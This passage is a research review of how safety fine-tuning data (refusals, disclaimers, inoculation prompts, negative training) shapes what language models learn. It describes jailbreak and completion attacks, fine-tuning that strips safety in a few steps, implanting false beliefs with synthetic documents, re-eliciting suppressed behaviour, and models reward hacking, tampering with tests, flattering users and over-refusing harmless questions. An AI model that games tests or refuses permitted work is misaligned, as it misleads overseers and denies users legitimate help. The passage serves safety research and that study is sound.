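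Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentrated effect on the opening of an answer to a shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the raw Llama model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent without any safety training. The raw model had already learned from ordinary writing that people who begin this way seldom go on to help, so safety training has to do little more than make such an opening likely.

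The same logic applies in reverse when a safe model is trained on harmful answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and examined the loss at each token position. The loss was highest at the first few tokens, to which the safe model assigned low probability. The gradients were also largest there, as expected from the factor $1 - p_y$. After six training steps, the share of harmful outputs had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

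After a model is trained on harmful examples, opening with a refusal may no longer prevent it from producing harmful content. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba on such examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would begin with a refusal. The model still went on to produce harmful content for 22 of the 32 requests where that probability was at least 0.9, and for 52 of the 68 where it was between 0.6 and 0.9.

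In the raw Llama model's training, refusals were always followed by more refusing, and its figure was 2.1 percent. The coding model had just been trained to write harmful text, and a refusing opening no longer reliably led to a full refusal. Tian and colleagues address this by training on the complete refusal while keeping the first token's probabilities close to those of the original safe model. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Because training covers the complete refusal, if the trusted refusals restate a request, the restated words also count towards the loss.

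### Harmful openings that the loss leaves out

Some researchers put harmful answers into safety training and use a loss mask to keep the model from learning to write them. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call their version Decoupled Refusal Training. They noticed that refusals in safety data nearly always come at the start of the answer. Meta's Llama 3 chat models had learned the same pattern. Across 800 requests disguised by various attacks, the 70-billion-parameter model refused within the first five tokens 441 times and later only twice.

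Each of their training examples consists of a harmful request $q$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. The loss is

$$L = -\log P(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{“sorry”} \mid q, h_{<t})$$

In the first term, the model reads the request and the beginning of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$, and learns to continue with the refusal. In the second, it learns to write "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. The harmful tokens appear only as context, to the right of the bar. Yuan and colleagues say they left these tokens out of the loss so that the model would not learn to produce harmful content and then refuse.

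The mask matters because it keeps the harmful opening out of the loss. Without it, training would raise the probability of every token in that opening, including the improbable ones at the beginning, which is how Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety in six steps. The model would learn to stop and refuse after a harmful opening, but it would also learn to produce one. The main experiments don't include a run without the mask, so its effect is inferred from the formula, though the inference is fairly safe.

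The second term of the loss actively makes the harmful tokens less likely. After "John Doe works as a", a step towards "sorry" lowers the logit of "carpenter" in proportion to its probability, 0.84 in the earlier example, and that of "nurse" in proportion to only 0.04. The step therefore lowers the logit of the most likely unwanted word the most, in the context where the developer wants to remove it. So training on data that repeats the unwanted sentence many times can make the model less likely to write it.

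Yuan and colleagues used the method to train models on 3,000 safety examples and 60,000 ordinary helpful answers, then tested them with six attacks. Starting from the raw Llama 3 70B, the attacks succeeded an average of 70.6 percent of the time after conventional safety training and 8.8 percent after the new method. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed. One attack removes the chat formatting and phrases the request as text to be completed, which makes a refusal at the beginning less natural. It succeeded 95 percent of the time against conventional training and 4 percent against the new method.

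An ablation in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* tests the two terms separately. With only the first, the completion attack succeeded 25 percent of the time, but an attack that hides the request in unfinished computer code still succeeded 88 percent of the time. Adding only the second term to conventional training reduced the code attack's success rate to 28 percent. Training the model to refuse at every position evidently matters more than showing it one switch from harm to refusal. However, the model also refused too much, turning down 64 percent of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 18.8 percent after conventional training. Adding 200 such questions to the training data reduced this to 18 percent but slightly increased the attack success rate, from 8.8 to 13.2 percent.

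Qi and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy, training the model on answers that begin harmfully and turn into refusals. They report that, deep into harmful answers, this made the model's predictions differ more from the raw model's, and that it often made common attacks less effective. When Yuan and colleagues ran it as a comparison, the completion attack succeeded 25 percent of the time, the same as with their own first term alone. Preference optimisation can also affect more than the opening of an answer, because it makes rejected answers less likely. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version that trains in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. All these methods expose the model to more harmful text in training than ordinary refusals would, and the model does better on tests of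 its behaviour.

### Training on the request as well

A developer who gives training weight to prompts as well as answers, as Chatterjee and colleagues did with general instruction data, would teach the model to write harmful requests. The wording of a request may also spread more than the wording of a refusal. In "Is John Doe a carpenter?", the word "carpenter" is much less predictable than when the refusal repeats it. At equal weight, the update formula therefore gives the first occurrence a larger push, and its probability is more likely to fall below the threshold at which Sun and colleagues saw priming. A developer worried about this spread should be more concerned about training on the request than about training on a refusal that restates it.

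The weight can differ between datasets, so she could keep some weight on ordinary prompts, where Chatterjee and colleagues often found a benefit, and set it to zero for harmful ones. She could also vary the weight within the answer. Masking the words "John Doe is a carpenter" would train the model on the rest of the refusal without directly training it to produce those five tokens, though it might still copy them from the question.

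### Refusal statements, reasons and cue words

A refusal usually combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, asked what each part teaches a model. They fine-tuned four raw models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They used another language model to rewrite the refusals so that some versions kept only the statement, some only the explanation (which they call the rationale), and some both. They also compared rationales that named the requested action with rationales that referred to it in general terms. For a request about making counterfeit money, one version begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and the other says that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

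They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on two sets of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered, which should be low for the harmful sets and high for the harmless ones.

| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
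|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Rationale that names the action | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Rationale in general terms | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |

The stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", made the model refuse harmless questions, especially when the statement came first. Moving it to the end of the answer raised the share of XSTest questions that the model answered from 39 to 60 percent. Leaving it out and training only on rationales, which are several sentences about what is wrong with a request, did little damage to safety. On four benchmarks of disguised harmful requests, the Llama model complied 20 percent of the time after training on rationales alone, 21 percent after training on both parts and 25 percent after training on statements alone. For Mistral 7B, the figures were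 15, 16 and 27 percent. Models trained on rationales were therefore somewhat harder to trick than models trained only on statements, which is the opposite of what one would expect if writing about a harmful subject made a model more willing to assist with it.

The last two rows of the table are the closest to a test of restating. Rationales that named the action made the model much better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones. Kim and Kim suggest that a specific explanation gives the model more information about why a request was refused. Compliance with harmful requests was slightly higher with these rationales, by one and three percentage points for Llama and by two and five for Mistral. But these models answered more requests of every kind, so a general shift towards answering explains the small rise about as well as reinforcement does.

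To find out why stock statements cause needless refusals, Kim and Kim deleted words from the questions and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about its first token. They inspected the results for 79 harmless questions by hand. After training on rationales alone, the Llama model relied on words that carried the question's meaning in 78 cases. After training on both statements and rationales, it did so in only 7 cases and relied on the alarming word in 48. The problem can occur without refusal language. A model whose rationales all began with "Thank you for asking!" answered 44 percent of the XSTest questions, compared with 71 percent without that greeting. Replacing the single stock statement with fifteen different ones raised the share of questions answered from 39 to 55 percent. When every refusal has the same opening, the model seems to associate that opening with whatever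 words the harmful requests have in common.

A further experiment tested this with five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, Kim and Kim trained a model on the same 256 harmful requests. About 51 of the requests contained the word, and only those got a refusal statement in addition to a rationale. Kim and Kim then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The model with refusal statements attached to "shoot" answered 72 percent of the harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88 percent for the model trained on rationales alone. The share fell from 64 to 52 percent for "steal", from 80 to 70 for "drug", and from 82 to 76 for "kill", a difference of three questions. The largest drop, from 60 to 36 percent for "money", is misleading because the models with statements attached to the other four words also answered only 42 percent of the "money" questions.

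Even so, for each of the five words, the model trained on refusal statements with that word answered the fewest questions about it. The word had appeared in about fifty requests, each followed by the same kind of refusal, and the model learned to refuse when it saw the word in an innocent question. Repetition did affect other contexts here, but it spread the refusal rather than the harmful content. In Doe's case, the equivalent damage would be a model that declines to discuss carpentry or anyone called John.

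### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained models on refusals that differ only in whether they restate the request and then measured how likely the restated words became elsewhere, though the literature on refusals is large and one may exist. Kim and Kim varied something similar but measured whether models complied, not the probability of particular words. An inexpensive test would train one model on "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a carpenter", a second on "I can't help with that" after the same questions, and a third on the restating refusal with the loss masked on its last five words. Comparing the probability of "carpenter" after "John Doe works as a" in the three models would show whether restating the request affects that probability, and whether the effect comes from reading the words or from learning to write them.

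A study that counted words in the models' answers instead could easily get the wrong result. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with the researchers' own harm score. The score adds ten points for every word from a list that includes "hack", "stalk", "illegal", "harm" and "address", even when the word is part of a longer one. A sound refusal that says the information "would be harmful and illegal", and that the model "cannot address" the request, therefore scores 30. Dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words score 0. When the researchers fine-tuned one of their models on harmful examples, it went from refusing all ten test requests to refusing two, yet its harm score improved from 24 to 20 because it lost the listed words that its refusals had contained. Ten requests and single runs are too few to rank the defences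 they were comparing, but the fault in the score doesn't depend on sample size.

Their measure of refusal has a related problem, because it counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal. That would include the answers Tian and colleagues found, which begin by refusing and then supply the harmful content. The harm score gives ten points to "I can't help you stalk someone" and none to "I can't help with that", so a model trained to restate requests would look more harmful than its counterpart even if both refused everything.

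## Training text that labels its content as false or harmful

Instead of a refusal, the developer could train on the sentence about John Doe and put a warning in front of it: "The next claim is private and nobody should repeat it: John Doe is a carpenter." A person would understand that the warning governs what follows. In the next-token loss, the warning is only more context. If $\ell$ is the label and $x$ the labelled text, training lowers

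$$L = -\log P(x \mid \ell)$$

and so makes the claim likelier after the warning. The developer is concerned with the probability of the claim where there is no warning, which the loss doesn't include. The model could lower its loss by learning that Doe is a carpenter, and it would then say so anywhere. It could also learn that texts with this warning call Doe a carpenter, and say so only after the warning. Both fit the training data equally well, so only experiments can show which one a model learns.

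### Implanting a false claim

The most direct evidence comes from attempts to train false claims into models. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model generates thousands of documents that treat a claim as fact, and researchers train another model on them as if they were ordinary web text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measured how deeply this method implants such claims.

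For each claim, the researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposed specific documents, wrote them and revised them. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and excluded it from the training loss. In the standard run, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

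They did this separately for 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The claims they call egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, contradict basic knowledge. Subtler ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, sound reasonable until someone checks them. The rest concern recent events that could easily have happened, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour.

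Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean that the model behaves as if the claim were true. They mainly measured the share of answers that another model judged to fit the false claim better than the true one. They asked the model open and multiple-choice questions. In a test called context comparison, they showed it full descriptions of the true and the false world and asked which was more likely. They also asked about consequences of the claim, such as a bakery's oven maintenance budget, which would be higher if the ovens ran hotter.

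Belief in the plausible claims was firm, and it fell only slightly when the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. Belief in the egregious claims was less stable. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Adding a disclaimer

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with notices that the content was false. The simplest was a sentence at the top of every document describing the text as synthetic and planted to give language models a false belief. A longer notice also summarised the false world and identified which parts were untrue. In another version, they trained the model on generated conversations instead of documents, with an instruction that stated the false claims, labelled them as false, and told the model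 to pretend they were true. They removed all these notices before testing. The table shows how much each one reduced belief.

| Notice in the training text | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence disclaimer on documents | Reduced | Little or no effect |
| Disclaimer that lists the false parts | Reduced | Little or no effect |
| Disclaimer in conversations | Reduced | No effect |
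| Instruction to pretend, on documents | Prevented | Reduced on some tests |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | Prevented | Prevented |

Models still learned the plausible claims when the disclaimers were more conspicuous, including one that labelled the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". Yet when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models readily pointed to the disclaimer. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models don't use this ability to recognise false documents during training, or do use it and learn the content anyway.

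The researchers also rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the apparent credibility of the sources had little effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Disclaimers probably had more effect on egregious claims because those claims were harder to implant. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training was a good predictor of how strongly it believed the claim afterwards. Belief in most claims appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept increasing with more. For a plausible claim, 40,000 documents may have been so many more than needed that disclaimers could weaken the effect of every document without changing the final score. Repeating the comparison with 2,000 documents might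 therefore show that disclaimers reduce belief somewhat. It would also be closer to ordinary safety data, which seldom contains tens of thousands of texts asserting the same false claim.

Even with that reservation, this is the clearest case so far of training that reinforces unwanted content despite a warning. After training on texts labeled as false, the models accepted claims they had mostly rejected before. In people, corrections usually lower belief. Psychologists once suspected that correcting a myth could make it more believable by making it more familiar, but later studies mostly failed to replicate this backfire effect. The comparison with models is loose, because a correction gives reasons to reject a myth, whereas these documents supported their claims at length under a one-line disclaimer.

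The claim that John Doe is a carpenter resembles the plausible claims. It doesn't conflict with anything else the model has learned, so the model has no grounds apart from a label to discount it. Labelling the claim "false" would be inaccurate, because it is true and the developer only wants the model not to disclose it. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models believed labelled claims. A model could believe a private fact without disclosing it, so their results don't show whether a label such as "private" would teach a model to withhold the fact.

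### Labels that reduce what a model learns

Some labels do keep a model from carrying a trained behaviour into other contexts. In October 2025, two groups independently published a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a label, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" above every training example, the model almost never answered in Spanish once they removed the instruction, though it still often wrote in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead removed the capitals but left the Spanish.

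The method also worked on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, for instance by expressing hostility towards humans. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" above the training examples greatly reduced this wider effect, while the model still learned to write insecure code. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a very similar prompt that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not.

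Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other problems. In one, they trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programming solutions that cheat by returning the one value the visible test expects. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. To each training prompt they added an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, for example that the code should pass the one visible test and fail on everything else. They then tested the trained model without the instruction. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well.

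These prompts repeat unwanted content directly, by naming it in every training example. The behaviour was less common after this training than after training on the same bad answers without the prompt, so naming it prevented some of the harm that the answers would otherwise have done.

### Why the wording matters

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows some trait in a context $C$. The model before training is $M_0$, and $M_s$ is the model after training with the instruction $s$ in every prompt. The neutral context is $C_0$, the context with the instruction is $C_s$, and $T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training answers. If training brings the model all the way to that level, then

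$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr)$$

The bracketed term is what the model still has to learn after the instruction has brought out the trait. The factor $k$ is the share of that learning that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose every training answer cheats, so $T^*$ is 100 percent. Before training, the model cheats 5 percent of the time when asked normally and 90 percent of the time when told to cheat. Training without the instruction would raise the ordinary rate from 5 to 100 percent. Training with the instruction would raise the instructed rate by only 10 points, and even if all of that increase carried over, the ordinary rate would rise only to 15 percent. The next-token update also shrinks when the instruction makes the unwanted answer probable, because it pushes a token up in proportion to $1 - p$.

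A label can protect a model in two ways. It can make the content predictable, which shrinks the bracket, or it can confine what the model learns to labelled text, which shrinks $k$. There is some evidence for both. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues measured eight traits of style, such as brevity and playfulness, under different instructions. The value of $k$ was usually close to 1, so what the model learned carried over almost completely and the protection came from predictability. In most of their main settings, the prompts that best brought out a behaviour before training also tended to be the best at preventing it later, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

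The cheating experiment with Qwen 2 doesn't fit this account. None of the inoculation prompts made that model cheat before training, because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but they still reduced cheating afterwards. The model may have learned what the instruction meant early in training, which made the remaining examples predictable, or it may have linked the cheating to the instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of inoculation's effect to the presence of a fixed prompt during training, regardless of its content. Confinement would explain that part of the effect.

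This distinction helps explain the difference between disclaimers and the instruction to pretend. The notice "This document is false" hardly helps the model predict which falsehood will follow. If it raised the probability of "450" in a baking text from 1 to 5 percent, the push on that token would only fall from 0.99 to 0.95. The instruction to pretend contained the false claims that the model was supposed to act on, so Llama could give most of the expected answers before any training.

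Predictability can't be the full explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false world and still failed. The instruction to pretend didn't fully prevent belief either when it was placed on documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it worked in conversations because the model was playing a role, so training changed the role-playing part of the model instead of the part that answers sincerely. This is plausible, but they didn't look inside the model to check. The conversation format alone doesn't explain the difference, because the disclaimers in their other conversations had no such effect.

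The warning about Doe, "The next claim is private", has the same weakness as the short disclaimer because it doesn't make "carpenter" more predictable. An instruction such as "Always reveal that John Doe is a carpenter" would, so it would probably reduce what the model learned from the sentence that follows. But it would also put the secret into every training prompt, where the loss mask would have to cover it. If the developer can choose the data, leaving the sentence out is simpler. Inoculation makes more sense when the unwanted content is mixed with something worth learning.

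### How the protection fails

Small changes in wording can weaken inoculation. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to praise users who were always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" reduced it much less. A label can also stop a model from learning a trait the researchers want. When they tried to teach GPT-4.1 mini to be empathetic without being playful, an instruction to be playful kept it from learning either trait, probably because playful answers already tend to be warm.

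Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that inoculation weakens with longer training, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the prompt. In two of the six models they tested, training with an inoculation prompt made the model more likely to misbehave when asked. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on cheating code with the prompt cheated more on request, and complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, than the same model trained without it.

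Models trained this way can also still produce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated against emergent misalignment could still show it after a system prompt as harmless as "You write secure code." According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, later work has found that statements resembling an inoculation prompt can trigger the misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts that bring a suppressed behaviour back in Qwen 2.5 models. The most effective prompts put the model in an internal state close to its state during the labelled training. Similarity between these internal states predicted the return of the behaviour better than similarity in wording did, but the paper describes this result as a correlation and covers only two behaviours.

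This is a serious drawback if the content is a secret. Training on the warned sentence directly raises the probability of "carpenter" after the warning, so anyone who types the warning, or something the model processes similarly, could get the answer. The label doesn't prevent reinforcement in that context, and at best it limits how much the reinforcement spreads to other contexts. Tan and colleagues distinguish inoculation from unlearning because the inoculated knowledge can still leak out.

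Developers use the method despite these limits. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe inoculation in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites evidence that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts and their scores rather than on fixed answers.

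### Teaching a model what a label means

A label with no prior meaning can work if the model is first trained on what it means. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen 2.5 7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers that were both capitalised and in Spanish, with one of these names in the prompt. "You are Bob" protected the model from picking up Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and they couldn't explain why.

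Korbak and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a model's initial training by tagging documents as good or bad, so that a developer could later ask for good text. According to *Safety Pretraining*, this led to lower toxicity than fine-tuning did, in models with around 100 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model could learn the contrast between the tags because it trained on huge numbers of documents with each one, across many subjects, and the tag helped it predict what kind of text would come next.

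Tags can also affect what a model accepts as true. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave models definitions marked with one of two arbitrary tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, while definitions with the second did not. The models later relied more on new definitions that had the first tag. Slocum and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect that credible sources would increase belief, but they found no such effect for real or invented institutions. The two results are compatible because an arbitrary tag that has reliably predicted correct answers in training carries information that the name of a university in a generated article may not.

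*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows how much such learning depends on variety. It trains a model to believe any claim inside a "facts" tag, whereas a warning is meant to make the model reject the claim. The training documents covered many false facts, and each document came after a tag containing its fact. The more facts the training included, the more often the model believed a new one placed in the tag. On some tests, placing a fact in the tag worked almost as well as synthetic document fine-tuning on that fact.

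A warning label would presumably need similar examples. Each model in the disclaimer experiments learned one false claim, with the same kind of notice on every document about it. No other example showed the model how to answer a question about a disclaimed claim. A developer could teach this by training on hundreds of claims marked as private and others left unmarked, along with conversations in which the assistant declines to reveal the marked claims and freely states the unmarked ones. The developer could then add Doe's sentence with the same mark and test the model without it. Nobody seems to have tried this on private facts, and even if it worked, the sentence would remain in the model.

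The tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their documents shows that a label can affect when a model brings up a claim, even if the label carries no warning. A model trained on untagged documents alone, which made false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease, tended to mention the drug where it didn't belong, such as when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this. Adding the tag, and masking it so that the model never learned to write it, reduced it further while leaving belief in the claims mostly intact. The researchers explain that the model learned to bring up the claim only after the tag. When they trained on the tag without masking it, belief became weaker on some tests.

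The model had therefore learned the claim generally but had learned to raise it unprompted mainly in tagged text. A tag on Doe's sentence might similarly keep "carpenter" from spilling over into unrelated conversations, the effect Sun and colleagues measured. A user who asked what Doe does for a living would still get the right answer.

### Documents about behaviour

In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on generated documents that discussed whether the company's Claude models engage in reward hacking but contained no examples of it. Documents that said Claude often does this made the trained model more inclined to flatter users and occasionally led it to tamper with the tests in programming tasks. Documents that said Claude never does this left such behaviour unchanged or reduced it. Standard assistant training afterwards removed the most serious forms of the behaviour.

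Both sets of documents mentioned reward hacking constantly, so both should have increased it if repetition alone made the behaviour more likely. The documents' claims about Claude evidently mattered more than how often they named the behaviour. This is consistent with the failure of disclaimers, because the documents that described Claude as honest did so throughout, while the disclaimed documents repeated a falsehood throughout and corrected it only once, at the top.

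*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on claims it knows to be false can make it misbehave more generally. The experiment used 12 facts about which the original model strongly preferred the truth. One set of training examples included an instruction to answer according to a false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. Both sets induced misalignment, but to different degrees. An instruction to pretend might therefore keep a model from believing a false claim while still teaching it something undesirable about honesty. Slocum and colleagues tested belief, so their results don't show whether their instruction had this side effect.

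### Rewriting the text instead of labelling it

*Safety Pretraining* rewrites harmful web pages before a model trains on them, which goes further than labeling them. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and two companies, scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite problematic pages in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lessons, producing over 100 billion tokens. One web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connects them to racism.

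The instructions for these rewrites called for a disclaimer or context before sensitive ideas, and required every sentence to be safe when read in isolation. The second requirement addresses the main weakness of a notice at the top of a page, which is that the model can learn a sentence such as "cakes bake at 450°F" without the notice. If the sentence is instead "Some bakers wrongly believe that cakes need 450°F", the model still learns to write "450°F", but in a sentence that labels it as wrong. Slocum and colleagues tested notices placed before a text, so their results don't show how well corrections within each sentence would work.

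The project turned its refusal dialogues, which it had made from the most harmful pages, into articles with a moral lesson. It also inserted a tag into the training data to flag potentially unsafe passages, and the model learns to predict this tag. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares possible continuations and favours those after which the tag is least likely. The tag can therefore be useful for detecting harmful text even if it does nothing to stop the model from learning the flagged passages.

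With all these measures together, the success rate of attacks on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, with no loss on standard tests of ability, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The model became safer even though its training data included many refusals that discussed the harmful request. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of those refusals, since filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags all changed together. In separate comparisons, when a model learned the tags only in fine-tuning, their effect disappeared after further training on harmless data. The paper takes this as a reason to introduce tags from the start.

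Rewriting suits material whose facts are worth keeping. The lynching page contains history that a model should know, so the aim was to change the presentation and keep the history. In the John Doe example, the fact itself is what the model should not learn. The sentence "It would be wrong to tell people that John Doe is a carpenter" is safe in tone and context, but a model trained on it can still learn his trade.

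## Training that pushes a text's probability down

Training on refusals that restate a claim, warnings followed by the claim, or rewritten versions of it teaches the model to write the claim in some form. The developer can instead train against a sentence such as "John Doe works as a carpenter", so that each repetition lowers the probability of those exact words in that exact context. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so other tokens gain whatever "carpenter" loses, and the developer doesn't choose which ones.

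### Where the lost probability goes

Training against a token $y$ with a step of size $\eta$ reverses the ordinary next-token update, so the logit of $y$ falls and every other logit rises:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\, p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Suppose that after "John Doe works as a" the model assigns 60 percent to "carpenter", 25 to "cook", 10 to "teacher" and 5 to "woodworker". A developer finds a document that calls Doe a woodworker and trains against that word. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of "woodworker" by 0.95 and raises the logits of the other three words by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. Each new probability is the old one times $e^{\Delta z}$, where $\Delta z$ is the change in that word's logit, divided by the sum of these products, which is 1.544. For "carpenter" this gives 0.60 × 1.822 / 1.544, or about 0.71. The table shows the results for all four words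 in percent, along with the results of training against "carpenter" instead.

| Next word | Before | After a step against "woodworker" | After a step against "carpenter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 60 | 71 | 45 |
| cook | 25 | 21 | 36 |
| teacher | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| woodworker | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The training step against "woodworker" raised the logits of "cook" and "teacher", but both words became less likely because it raised the logit of "carpenter" more. The probability of "woodworker" fell by less than 4 percentage points while that of "carpenter" rose by almost 11, so most of the gain came from words unrelated to the training example. The developer's attempt to remove a rare description of Doe's job made the usual one more likely. Two more such steps would raise the probability of "carpenter" to about 90 percent.

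For a small step, the log probability of any other word $k$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_k \approx \eta\,\Bigl(p_k + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr)$$

The sum covers all the words, including $y$, and comes to 0.435 here. When $y$ is "woodworker", the threshold above which another word gains probability is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, and only "carpenter" exceeds it. When $y$ is "carpenter", the threshold is negative, so every other word gains. Training against a likely word spreads its probability across the other words, while training against an unlikely one tends to concentrate probability on the most likely word.

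Training that lowers one output's probability can concentrate probability on the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved for a simplified model that the word being trained against always loses probability and the most likely of the other words always gains it. The effect on the remaining words depends on the starting distribution. If it is flat, all the other words gain equally. If it has a sharp peak, as a language model's predictions often do, nearly every word except the most likely one loses probability. In a simulation with 50 possible outputs, they trained against one whose probability was about 1 in 100,000. The top output gained probability, and the others lost it, including several that had been fairly likely.

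The factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks in ordinary training, but here it approaches 1 as the token becomes rare, so the updates continue at full strength long after the model has stopped writing the word. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, therefore has no built-in limit.

### Words that share features

So far the calculation has treated each logit as something that training can move separately. Ren and Sutherland's proof makes a similar simplification, since it lets training change only the last layer of the network. In a real model, the logit of a word is the product of two lists of numbers, $z_k = W_k \cdot h$. Here $h$ is the network's internal state at that position and $W_k$ is a vector that belongs to the word, called its unembedding. Training moves $h$ as well, and a step against $y$ moves it by

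$$\Delta h = \eta\,\Bigl(\sum_j p_j W_j - W_y\Bigr)$$

This shifts the state towards the likely words and away from $y$. "Woodworker" and "carpenter" probably have similar vectors, because they appear in similar sentences, so a state that moves away from one also tends to move away from the other. Training against "woodworker" therefore raises the probability of "carpenter" because it is the most likely word, but also lowers it because the two words are similar. The net effect depends on the model.

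This training also pushes down the probability of every word in the example unless the developer prevents it. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), researchers trained a dialogue model against malicious replies such as "i shall take my revenge". The model's predictions on ordinary test data stayed the same, but almost every word in the malicious replies became less likely. The paper argues that a polite model should ideally avoid only the words that carry the malice, here "take my revenge". In the Doe example, the developer could use a loss mask to lower the probability of "carpenter" without training against "works as a".

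### The DPO loss

In practice, developers seldom train against a text in isolation. They more often make it the rejected answer in DPO, whose loss for a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

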